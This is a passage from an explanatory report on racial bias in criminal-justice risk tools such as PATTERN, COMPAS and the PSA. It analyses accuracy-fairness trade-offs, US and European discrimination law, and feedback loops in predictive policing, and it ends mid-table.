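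Another proposal is to count convictions instead of arrests. In the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022), the ACLU asks for this change to PATTERN, the federal prison tool. According to the ACLU, the Justice Department refused in 2020 because it lacked conviction data and wanted figures comparable with other agencies' figures. The ACLU suggests the department could at least leave out minor offences and returns to custody for breaking the rules of supervision.

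Counting convictions instead of arrests would exclude many arrests that the evidence did not support, but it would still miss people whom police never catch. If courts in the invented town convicted two-thirds of the people arrested on each side, the recorded rate would fall from 30% to 20% on the east side and from 20% to 13.3% on the other. East-siders would still look one and a half times as risky.

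Developers can also replace arrests with convictions in a tool's inputs. Pennsylvania's commission did this because past arrests predicted reoffending differently for different races. Mayson notes that the change made the tool less accurate overall. It also didn't change the outcome the tool is trained on, so minor arrests after release can still count as reoffending.

A tool can also be tested against several outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends checking whether a result holds for both rearrest and missed court dates. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats outcomes as more trustworthy when they depend less on police resources, and gives missed court dates and breaches of parole conditions as examples. Courts record missed dates fairly directly, but missing court is not the same as committing a crime.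 Parole breaches are a doubtful choice because officers decide how closely to watch people and which breaches to report. Skeem and Lowenkamp treated any arrest or revocation of supervision as potentially the most biased outcome they tested.

The most ambitious remedy is to estimate the crimes missing from arrest records. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a method for estimating how much offending goes unobserved and, from that, how biased a tool's scores are. Such corrections can address distortions that remain when a tool is changed to predict a different outcome. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that fairness adjustments may then not reduce accuracy in any way that matters. But a correction is only as accurate as its estimate of how many offenders police catch in each group. An adjustment based on drug arrests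 would lower Black defendants' scores, while one based on the robbery figures would raise them. Police data alone are not enough to determine which is right for a particular court, because they leave out unreported crimes and rarely show why a reported crime did not lead to an arrest.

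## The trade-off between accuracy and fairness

A court that equalises error rates between groups usually has to make less accurate decisions. How much accuracy it loses depends on what the court would otherwise do and on how well arrests measure crime.

### One threshold or several

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, consider a court that wants to prevent violent crime but counts each detention as a harm. As in Long's argument, if detention does the same harm to everyone, the court should use a single risk threshold, whatever a defendant's race. If it has a fixed number of jail places, it should fill them with the riskiest people, which again means one threshold. They proved that if the court must also equalise detention rates or false positive rates across racial groups, the rule that prevents the most crime generally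 needs a different threshold for each group.

Two hypothetical groups, C and D, each contain 1,000 people, 300 of whom would reoffend if released, but the risk of reoffending varies more from person to person in group C.

| Risk of reoffending | People in group C | People in group D |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 320 | 80 |
| 30% | 360 | 840 |
| 10% | 320 | 80 |

Suppose the court can detain 400 people. With one threshold, it detains everyone with a 50% risk. To equalise the false positive rates, it has to release 100 of these people from group C and detain 100 people with a 30% risk from group D.

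| | One threshold | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Detained in group C | 320 | 220 |
| Detained in group D | 80 | 180 |
| False positive rate in group C | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| False positive rate in group D | 5.7% | 15.7% |
| Reoffenders released | 400 | 420 |
| Non-reoffenders detained | 200 | 220 |

Each swap jails a less risky person instead of a riskier one. The court therefore releases 20 more reoffenders and detains 20 more people who would not have reoffended. In return, it detains the same share of non-reoffenders in both groups. The impossibility theorem does not explain this loss of accuracy, because the base rates are equal.

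To estimate the trade-off in Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants. They fitted their own model to predict violent rearrest within two years, without using race, and set each rule to detain 30% of defendants. They counted detainees as low-risk if a single threshold would have released them, and measured added crime as the increase in violent crime by released defendants.

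| What the court equalises between races | Low-risk share of detainees | Added violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later violent arrest, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

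Suppose a court handles 1,000 defendants and detains 300, and 50 of the 700 it releases go on to commit a violent crime. Given the percentages above, equalising the false positive rates would add three or four violent crimes. The court would also detain 42 people it would otherwise have released, in place of 42 others.

These estimates compare each rule with the best possible use of the model, not with what judges do now. In the New York bail simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, a model could reduce both crime and racial disparities compared with judges' decisions. A county where judges' current decisions are poor may therefore be able to reduce both before it has to trade one off against the other.

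The estimates also assume full equality and a fixed number of detentions, but a court could relax either requirement. People just above and just below a threshold have nearly the same risk, so the first few swaps in who is detained add very little risk, and later ones add more. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes letting groups' false negative rates differ by a small tolerance, but does not estimate the benefit. A court could also raise the threshold for everyone, which would reduce needless detention in every group but release more people who would reoffend. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest this, along with collecting better data and replacing jail with supervision, so that mistakes do less harm.

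Even the kind of equality that COMPAS's defenders prefer can require more than one threshold. In each group in the example, half the people detained under the single threshold would have reoffended, but 20.6% of those released from group C reoffend, compared with 28.3% from group D. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) shows how to find the most accurate decisions that equalise both rates across the groups. The method uses each person's group and may have to decide some cases at random.

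### The argument for treating similar risks alike

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) used these results to argue generally against designing tools to satisfy formal definitions of fairness. They proposed estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risks alike. Under this approach, error rates are a poor measure of a court's fairness because they depend on how risk is distributed on both sides of the threshold. For example, Group C has the higher false positive rate even though the court applies the same threshold to both groups.

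The same reasoning can support using a protected trait. Women commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar records, so a tool that does not account for sex overstates women's risk and can lead to needlessly harsh decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that some places, such as Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women for this reason.

They also argue that calibration is too weak a safeguard. In an example from the 2017 study, 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. An official who wants to protect white defendants uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated for both races, and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Banks did something similar in redlining,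 when they judged applicants by neighbourhood and ignored their individual finances.

In this case, a more accurate score for white defendants would also be fairer, so accuracy and fairness do not conflict. A developer who left out information through carelessness could cause the same harm as one who did so on purpose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any developer had done so deliberately, but their simple model ranked Broward County defendants by risk slightly better than COMPAS did, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73.

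Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold is not always best. A lender might set different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a university may want a diverse class as well as strong individual applicants. In the 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues say that decisions designed to satisfy the usual definitions of fairness are typically "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal the decision-maker cares about, which can include reducing disparities.

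The argument depends on accurate estimates of risk. If arrests are racially biased, a single threshold on the risk of rearrest holds people to different standards. Corbett-Davies and co-authors acknowledge this in both papers, and prefer to predict arrests for violent crime because they think those are less biased.

### Whether the cost is real

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this problem undermines the idea that making predictions fairer makes them less accurate. Their main evidence comes from ProPublica's file of COMPAS scores. They used weighting, matching and a machine-learning method called a causal forest to compare Black people with others with similar recorded traits. They conclude that being Black raises a person's score by 12% to 19%, depending on the method.

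These methods can isolate an effect of race only if the comparison includes everything else that affects the score and differs between the groups. The study reports controlling for criminal history, but its table of variables contains no measure of it, only traits such as sex, year of birth, marital status, language and custody status. Black defendants in Broward were more likely to have prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending, so at least some of the 12% to 19% probably reflects their records.

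Adding criminal history would not fully solve the problem. If biased policing lengthened those records, they are one of the ways race affects the score, and controlling for them would hide part of that effect. If the records reflect real differences in offending, the estimate would wrongly attribute the effect of those differences to race when they are left out. The estimate therefore shows a gap between people who are alike in some respects, but it does not show that COMPAS gives Black people higher scores than others who are equally likely to offend.

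The study's second finding is that common models amplify bias. Black people in the file were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high COMPAS score. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression on the file, Black people were 2.66 times as likely as others to be classified as high risk. The researchers attribute the increase to biased arrest data, but they trained the regression to reproduce COMPAS scores, not to predict arrests. Yes-or-no predictions can also widen a gap when the data are sound, as in the earlier example of two groups with risks of 55% and 45%. The experiment is a good reason to be wary of yes-or-no classifications, but it does not show that COMPAS amplified the bias in its own training data, which Northpointe has not released.

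Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then imposed fairness constraints on their models and compared the predictions with two years of rearrest records. One constraint required equal rates of high-risk predictions for Black people and others, and another required equal error rates. The table adds up their results for the 1,244 people in each test, of whom 441 reoffended.

| | People flagged | Reoffenders flagged | Non-reoffenders flagged | Accuracy |
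|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before equalising flagging rates | 300 | 210 | 90 | 74.2% |
| After equalising flagging rates | 23 | 20 | 3 | 65.9% |
| Before equalising error rates | 431 | 290 | 141 | 76.5% |
| After equalising error rates | 219 | 180 | 39 | 75.9% |

The model that equalized flagging rates did so by flagging almost nobody. Predicting that no one would reoffend would have been right 64.5% of the time, so the model had lost nearly all its value. It can't have been merely correcting for racial bias in arrests, because it also flagged only 8 of the 179 reoffenders who were not Black, down from 55.

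The constraint on error rates supports their argument better, because overall accuracy barely changed. But the constrained model flagged about half as many people, so it wrongly flagged 102 fewer and missed 110 more who reoffended. Accuracy weights these errors equally. A court would welcome the change if it considered needless detention worse, but not if it worried mainly about crime. The result also does not contradict the Broward estimates, because those hold the number of detentions fixed.

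In the invented town, people on the east and west sides offend equally often, but police catch more of the offenders in the east. A court that jails the 500 people with the highest risk of arrest takes all of them from the east side and prevents 225 rearrests. If it jails 250 of the riskier people from each side instead, it prevents only 187 or 188. The fairer policy therefore looks less effective when measured by arrests, but the court stops 300 people from reoffending either way. The gap in rearrests arises only because police catch a larger share of offenders in the east.

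Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that a constraint does not reduce safety as long as it corrects for no more than the bias in the arrest data. This conditional claim is right, and they accept that a constraint could correct too much. However, their study does not measure actual offending, so it cannot show whether the condition holds. The condition is most plausible for tools that predict any rearrest, including drug arrests. It is less plausible for the violent arrests behind the Broward estimates, because the robbery and assault figures from 16 states suggest that police catch a smaller share of Black offenders. If that were true in Broward, equalising error rates would reduce safety more than the estimates suggest.

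They also argue in the article that many models can be equally accurate, so a developer can often find one with smaller disparities without losing accuracy. This argument does not depend on arrests being biased. It is compatible with the theorem about thresholds because the theorem concerns the best decisions a court could make with the information it has, and few tools are likely to be at that limit.

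### How better predictions reduce both problems

The accounting identity from Elzayn and Goldin shows more precisely how accuracy can help. Net miscalibration is a weighted average of the difference between the groups' reoffending rates among people with the same score. Net imbalance is a weighted average of the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Both give more weight to scores or outcomes where there are many people and both groups are well represented. For a score calibrated for the population as a whole, net miscalibration plus net imbalance equals the mean squared error times the difference between one group's share of the reoffenders and its share of the non-reoffenders.

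The identity follows from splitting up the statistical link between group and reoffending. A perfect score would explain the whole link, because every reoffender would score 1 and everyone else 0. A weaker score explains only a proportion of the variation in who reoffends, and it explains the same proportion of the link. The rest of the link must appear as miscalibration or imbalance.

For groups A and B in the earlier example, the difference in shares is 0.101 (55.6% minus 45.5%). Giving everyone a score of 45% would produce a mean squared error of 0.2475. This score is perfectly balanced, but five points too low for group A and five points too high for group B.

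With an error of 0.22, the total is 0.101 × 0.22, or 0.0222. If the score is calibrated within each group, the whole total must be imbalance. If that imbalance is spread evenly, people in group A score 9.0 points higher on average than people in group B with the same outcome. Reducing the error to 0.20 lowers the total to 0.0202 and the gap to 8.2 points, so the more accurate score is only slightly fairer by this measure.

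A smaller total does not always mean smaller gaps, because violations in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose everyone in group B scores 0.40, while in group A reoffenders average 0.60 and non-reoffenders 0.40. The developer then improves the score for group A only:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of group A's reoffenders | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average score of group A's non-reoffenders | 0.40 | 0.35 |
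| Gap between A and B among reoffenders | +20 points | +25 points |
| Gap between A and B among non-reoffenders | 0 | −5 points |
| Mean squared error | 0.22 | 0.2075 |
| Total from the identity | 0.0222 | 0.0210 |

Both gaps grow, but the total falls because one is positive and the other negative. Group B's non-reoffenders have gained nothing from the improvement and now score higher than group A's. Elzayn and Goldin stress that gaps that cancel arithmetically may still not be morally acceptable. A regulator who cares about the largest gap has to check each gap separately.

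Their experiments with the COMPAS data show both effects. As they gave models more facts about each defendant, the error and the total fell together, much as the identity predicts. But when they penalised a model for the gap between Black and white reoffenders' scores, the gap among non-reoffenders reversed.

The identity is consistent with the Broward estimates because they apply to different situations. Better information can make predictions both more accurate and fairer, but a court that equalises error rates using the information it already has will usually lose accuracy. The identity also takes the recorded outcome as given, so predicting biased arrests more accurately would count as progress.

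### A fairer version of PATTERN

Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, tested a direct way to trade off accuracy and fairness in PATTERN, the federal prison tool. They found its scores were not well calibrated by race. Developers normally choose the points for each factor to predict rearrest as well as possible, then check for fairness. Hester and colleagues instead added a penalty that grows when the link between score and rearrest differs by race. The setting λ controls how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

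On its own, the penalty could produce perverse rules, such as giving lower scores to people with more serious records. The team therefore required the score to rise with criminal history and fall as prisoners complete more programmes.

The penalised version was better calibrated within racial groups and ranked people almost as well.

| Prisoners | AUC of PATTERN | AUC of penalised version | Change |
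|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| Hispanic | 0.77 | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| Black | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| White | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| Asian | 0.84 | 0.84 | None |
| Native American | 0.70 | 0.70 | None |

Overall, the penalised version would wrongly rank the non-reoffender as higher risk in about one more of every 100 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender. Hispanic prisoners' scores lost the most accuracy. The penalty targets calibration, not error rates, so the penalised version could still wrongly flag a larger share of non-reoffenders in one group than in another.

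When base rates differ, predicting the average rearrest rate for everyone does not produce calibration within groups, as the score of 45% for everyone in groups A and B shows. Hester and colleagues are therefore mistaken in that case to conclude that forcing perfect calibration would leave a tool that predicts the average for everyone. A model that can use race can be calibrated within groups without losing accuracy, because the best predictions from all the available facts are calibrated for each race. PATTERN does not use race, so its designers can improve calibration only by moving points away from the values that predict rearrest best. Part of the accuracy lost in the penalised version therefore results from keeping race out of the score.

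## Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Developers keep race out of risk scores largely for legal reasons. Discrimination law distinguishes *disparate treatment* from *disparate impact*. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a court jails Black defendants and releases white defendants with identical files. Disparate impact means that a rule burdens one group more than another without mentioning the trait. For example, jailing everyone with three past arrests may have a disparate impact if Black defendants in the court's area are more likely to have three.

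Disparate treatment and disparate impact correspond roughly to direct and indirect discrimination in European law. The US Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a racially unequal effect does not by itself violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so a claimant has to prove intent. By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights held in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), a case about Roma children in special schools, that statistics on a rule's effects can be enough to make a government justify it, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The EU's race equality directive covers fields such as work, education and housing but not criminal courts, so a European challenge to a bail or sentencing tool would rest mainly on the human rights convention. A separate EU directive on police data forbids profiling that results in racial discrimination.

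### Race as an input

Suppose 1,000 defendants, 800 white and 200 Black, have one past arrest each. Suppose also that, as Mayson found in New Orleans, a past arrest is weaker evidence of reoffending when the defendant is Black, so that 40% of the white defendants and 25% of the Black defendants reoffend. A tool that doesn't use race gives everyone the average score of 37%, which is 3 points too low for white defendants and 12 points too high for Black defendants. The error is larger for Black defendants because they are a smaller share of the group being averaged. With a threshold of 35%, the court flags all 1,000 defendants, while a tool that used race would flag only the white defendants.

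American courts would still treat that tool as a racial classification and apply *strict scrutiny*. The government would have to show that using race was the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest, and few policies pass this test. Hellman argues that discrimination law permits some uses of race, contrary to what lawyers assume, and that using race inside an algorithm can make the results more accurate and fairer. But if a court jailed a white defendant and released a Black defendant with the same record, the white defendant would have an obvious complaint.

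The European Court of Human Rights has said that nothing can justify a difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin. In the example, race alone determines who crosses the threshold, so the tool would probably fail this standard too.

### Postcodes and parents in prison

Deleting race from the data does not remove its influence if other facts are closely linked to it. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) includes such proxies among the ways a system can discriminate without anyone intending it. Another is learning from biased decisions. In the 1980s, a British medical school trained a program on its past admissions decisions, and the program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, as the staff had.

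Postcode is an obvious proxy for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. A parent's imprisonment, an item on the COMPAS questionnaire, is another where the authorities have imprisoned one race more than others. Neither item mentions race, so an American claimant would have to show that the developer chose it because it would burden a racial group, not just that the developer knew it would. Courts look for evidence of this purpose in the history of the decision, departures from normal procedure and the size of the disparity. Keeping postcode although it added nothing to accuracy would look suspicious, but a developer who kept it because it improved the prediction of arrests would probably win.

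The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar proxy in a 2015 case against the electricity company CHEZ. In a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the company had mounted meters six or seven metres up to prevent tampering. The court said this could be direct discrimination if the company did it because of the residents' ethnicity, and otherwise indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. By the same reasoning, police who used postcodes would have to show that using them was necessary for a legitimate aim. Better prediction of arrests should not be enough, because adding location can improve the prediction of arrests while making the prediction of offending worse, as it does in the invented town where police catch more offenders on the east side.

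Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination statutes protect only listed traits. If a tool penalises a white defendant because their mother went to prison, the defendant cannot claim racial discrimination, even though they had no control over her imprisonment. The list in the European Convention on Human Rights ends with "birth or other status", which might cover such a defendant.

### Sex as an input

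PATTERN uses separate score sheets for men and women because women reoffend less often than men with the same record. American courts review distinctions based on sex less strictly than those based on race, and ask whether the distinction is substantially related to an important government aim.

The US Supreme Court rejected a statistical argument for treating men and women differently in *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 and men at 21, and defended the law with figures showing that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drink-driving, against 0.18% of women. The arrest rate was much higher for men, but the law restricted all young men because of the 2%. The case for using sex in recidivism tools is stronger, because reoffending is much more common than drink-driving arrests were and sex is only one of several inputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted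 COMPAS's use of sex in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that it made the scores more accurate. The US Supreme Court has not ruled on whether recidivism tools may use sex.

European courts have both rejected and allowed differences in how men and women are treated. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported the difference. That ruling rested on a directive about goods and services, which does not apply to sentencing. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Russian law that exempted women, but not most men, from life imprisonment.

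### Separate thresholds by race

A county that wanted equal false positive rates might flag white defendants at a score of 5 and Black defendants at 6. This is plainly disparate treatment, since two people who both score 5 would get different decisions because of race. Strict scrutiny would apply, and satisfying a statistical definition of fairness is unlikely to count as a compelling interest. In 1991, Congress banned the use of different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment.

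In a rule on federally funded programmes, the Department of Justice (2025) accepts a narrow exception that sometimes lets a government use race to remedy its own identified past discrimination, if it tailors the remedy closely. A county with proof that its police had arrested Black residents without cause could try this argument, but it would have to show why a different threshold matched the harm and why correcting the records would not work. In Europe, a white defendant with a score of 5 could claim direct discrimination. EU law allows some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but that exception was written for fields such as employment and education, not for decisions about liberty.

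Developers have more legal freedom if they use race only while designing the tool. Hester and colleagues used racial data to choose PATTERN's points, but every prisoner would get the same points for the same facts. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court said that employers may consider in advance how to design a test that is fair to all races. But it ruled against New Haven for throwing out a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters had passed. Adjusting a risk tool's points before anyone is scored looks more like designing a fair test than throwing out its results, though a court could disagree if the only purpose was to reach a racial target.

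### What a disparate impact claim requires

A constitutional claim against most American tools would therefore fail, because the tools contain no racial classification and nobody can prove intent to discriminate. Even strong statistics may not prove intent. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a study of Georgia found that killers of white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as killers of Black victims, after allowing for other factors. The Supreme Court upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence because the study did not prove that anyone had discriminated in his case.

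A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent, but a statute or regulation must allow the claim. The argument usually has three stages. The claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The defendant must then justify the practice, for instance by showing that the scores predict rearrest. If the defendant succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose.

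Suppose a county's tool rates 45% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants as low risk, with an AUC of 0.70. An expert for the claimant finds another set of weights with the same AUC that rates 45% of white defendants and 36% of Black defendants as low risk. The county would struggle to justify keeping the first set. If the alternative had an AUC of 0.69, a drop about as large as Hester and colleagues' version of PATTERN required, the two sides would argue over whether it was good enough.

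Singh and Castillo's 78 nearly equivalent models suggest that alternatives often exist. But finding one takes data and expertise, which a defendant assessed by a secret formula does not have.

### The retreat from federal enforcement

The most relevant federal statute is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. It applies to many police departments and courts, but not to federal agencies such as the Bureau of Prisons. The statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. For decades, Justice Department regulations also prohibited methods with a discriminatory effect, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue under them, which left enforcement to the government.

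On 23 April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to start repealing the regulations behind it. The Department of Justice removed the ban on discriminatory effects from its Title VI rules on 10 December 2025, without seeking public comment. The department described its own enforcement of the ban since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic". It counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of all kinds for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and made about 21,600 awards in four years.

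The department argues that the threat of liability pushes organisations to balance outcomes by race, which the Constitution forbids. This worry is reasonable if a county responds to a disparity by setting separate thresholds, but much less so if it replaces arrests with convictions for everyone. The department also says disparities can still serve as evidence of intent, and it kept the rule that recipients should have racial data available.

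The Justice Department's position on neutral criteria is not entirely consistent. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that the Attorney General's July 2025 guidance advised recipients to check seemingly neutral criteria for racial impact. The December rule amended only the Title VI regulations. The department has separate regulations on discriminatory effects under the Safe Streets Act of 1968, which covers certain grants to police and courts, though the order to give enforcement low priority applies to those too.

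The Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change, effective 11 June, and the Department of Education followed in July. In *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) expect opponents to challenge the Education rule in court. A tracker by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program lists similar repeals at Interior and Commerce and a proposed one for housing.

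The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded on 9 June that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional as they stand. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the office believes claimants must show that a specific practice directly caused the disparity and name an equally effective alternative. If courts applied that standard to risk tools, a claim could fail because the proposed alternative's AUC was only 0.01 lower than the existing tool's.

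National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the DOJ opinion does not end private or state-law claims. Some states also have laws that cover public bodies. Illinois, for example, has since 2004 allowed people to sue state and local government over methods with a racially discriminatory effect.

### One tool in two places

Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, tested the PSA's scale for new arrests in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and across Kentucky. The Cook County sample was 82% Black and the Kentucky sample 83% white. Scores of 1 or 2 counted as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 5 or 6 as high. These are the results for defendants released before trial, with the false positive and false negative rates counting only high scores as flags:

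| | Cook County, white | Cook County, Black | Kentucky, white | Kentucky, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 6,569 | 29,727 | 133,647 | 27,683 |
| Rated low risk | 48.4% | 29.9% | 46.6% | 33.4% |
| Rated high risk | 9.1% | 12.5% | 9.9% | 16.2% |
| Rearrested | 13.2% | 19.9% | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| Low band: rearrested | 8.6% | 14.2% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| Medium band: rearrested | 16.1% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
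| High band: rearrested | 23.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| False positive rate | 8.0% | 11.5% | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| False negative rate | 83.7% | 83.8% | 79.8% | 69.5% |

Hamilton tested the PSA for disparate impact using the four-fifths rule from the employment guidelines, under which a group's rate of favourable results should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's. Black defendants got a low-risk rating 62% as often as white defendants in Cook County and 72% as often in Kentucky, so the PSA failed the test in both places. Judges' release decisions did not create the gap, because the figure was 58% for everyone scored in Cook County, including those who stayed in jail.

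Hamilton also reports a failure in the high-risk band, but this depends on dividing the white rate of high scores by the Black rate. The favourable result is avoiding a high score. In Cook County, 87.5% of Black defendants and 90.9% of white defendants avoided one, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 96%. The same ratio in Kentucky is 93%, so the PSA passes on the usual reading of the rule.

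*Test bias* here means miscalibration by race. Hamilton found it in both Kentucky and Cook County, but in opposite directions. If Black defendants in Kentucky had been rearrested at the white rate for each risk band, 12.1% would have been rearrested, but only 11.1% were. The PSA slightly overstated their risk, as a race-blind tool did in the example of 1,000 defendants. The same calculation for Cook County gives 14.8%, well below the actual 19.9%, so the PSA understated Black defendants' risk there. The gap was widest in the low band. In the high band, the sample is too small to rule out chance.

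*Differential validity* means that a tool's accuracy differs by race. In Cook County, the PSA ranked white defendants by risk more accurately than Black defendants, as measured by AUC, though its false negative rates were nearly equal. In Kentucky, it ranked both groups about equally well, and its high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both. Yet Black defendants in Kentucky who stayed out of trouble were 1.7 times as likely as white ones to get a high score.

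The same disparate impact therefore requires different responses in the two places. In Kentucky, Black and white defendants were rearrested at almost the same rate, so rearrest rates cannot justify giving Black defendants fewer low-risk ratings. In Cook County, where Black defendants were rearrested at a higher rate, giving them more low-risk ratings would increase the existing error unless the higher rate reflects heavier policing. These data cannot show whether it does.

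Hamilton attributes the disparity to criminal history, which contributes up to 11 of the scale's 13 possible points, with age contributing the other two. That is probably right, although an item's maximum points do not show how much it contributes to the gap. Criminal history also gives the PSA most of its predictive power, so a claimant who wanted a less discriminatory alternative would have to find one that used criminal records differently without predicting much worse.

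## Feedback loops and racial disparities in place-based policing

Place-based policing software can send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods without using any data on race, because the crime records it learns from depend partly on where police have already been. In a *feedback loop*, predictions influence where police patrol, patrols affect which crimes are recorded, and the software learns from those records to make its next predictions.

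Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. One patrol goes out each day and records one crime wherever it goes. If it always goes to the district with more recorded crimes, the totals after 100 days are 160 and 40. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%, and the new data cannot show that the districts have equal crime because the patrol never visited the second one.

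If the department instead divides patrols in proportion to the records, the first district gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new records. The false 60:40 split no longer grows, but it persists on average no matter how much data police collect.

Police misconduct can create the initial gap. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) identified thirteen jurisdictions that used or developed predictive tools while under investigation or court-monitored agreements over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They found that vendors gave too little assurance that their systems excluded data from such policing or corrected for it.

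PredPol flags the highest-ranked boxes, which resembles the rule of always sending police to the district with more records. But each crime's effect on its estimates fades, so the software soon stops flagging many boxes. In the jurisdiction Jabri studied, it flagged 1,924 boxes for daytime patrols over about nine months. Nearly half were flagged for fewer than six shifts, and about 6% for more than 100.

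### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the proportional rule as an urn of balls in two colours. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every day the department draws a ball, sends its one officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

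When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of each colour eventually settles at a random value. This value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour, and it does not depend on the true crime rate. With 60 and 40 balls at the start, the first district's final share averages 60% and falls between 50% and 70% about 95% of the time. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

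When crime rates differ, the feedback loop eventually sends almost all police to the district with the higher rate. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of police to match its share of crime, which would give B 52%. Instead, B's share is certain to approach 100%, because visits to B add slightly more balls to the urn, which lead to more visits to B.

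This result describes the infinite long run, and with rates so close, the process is extremely slow. The number of records in B grows roughly as the number in A raised to the power 1.1. If A and B each started with 100 records, B would typically need about 2.9 million patrol visits to reach two-thirds of the records. Discarding old records speeds up the loop. If the department used only the past year's records and made enough visits for chance to average out, B would reach two-thirds in three to four years.

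Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the inputs for how often police visit each place, for example by dividing each discovered crime by the probability of a visit. In the 60:40 example, a crime logged in the first district would initially count as 1/0.6, or 1.67, and one in the second as 1/0.4, or 2.5. Each district's count then rises by an average of one a day, so the false gap between them shrinks as a share of the total.

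| Rule for the daily patrol | First district after 100 days | Second district after 100 days | First district's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go where there are more records | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Go in proportion to records | 120 on average | 80 on average | 60% |
| Go in proportion, and correct for visits | 160 on average | 140 on average | 53% |

The correction requires data on where officers went, which many departments lack or will not release. The jurisdiction Jabri studied did not track its patrol cars. When The Markup asked agencies for records of visits to PredPol boxes, only two supplied any, and one agency's records covered only two days. No correction can help with a district that police never visit, because there are no discovered crimes to adjust.

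Crimes that residents report can enter the records wherever the patrol is, so they weaken the loop. If *w* is the weight on residents' reports and 1 − *w* the weight on crimes that officers discover, district A's long-run share in Ensign and colleagues' model is

*x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

where λ is A's share of all residents' reports, and κ is the two districts' combined reporting rate, times *w*, divided by the difference between B's and A's discovery rates, times 1 − *w*. If residents report crime at the true rates of 10% and 11%, then λ is 10/21 and κ is 21*w*/(1 − *w*). This gives B the following shares:

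| Weight on residents' reports | District B's long-run share |
|---|---|
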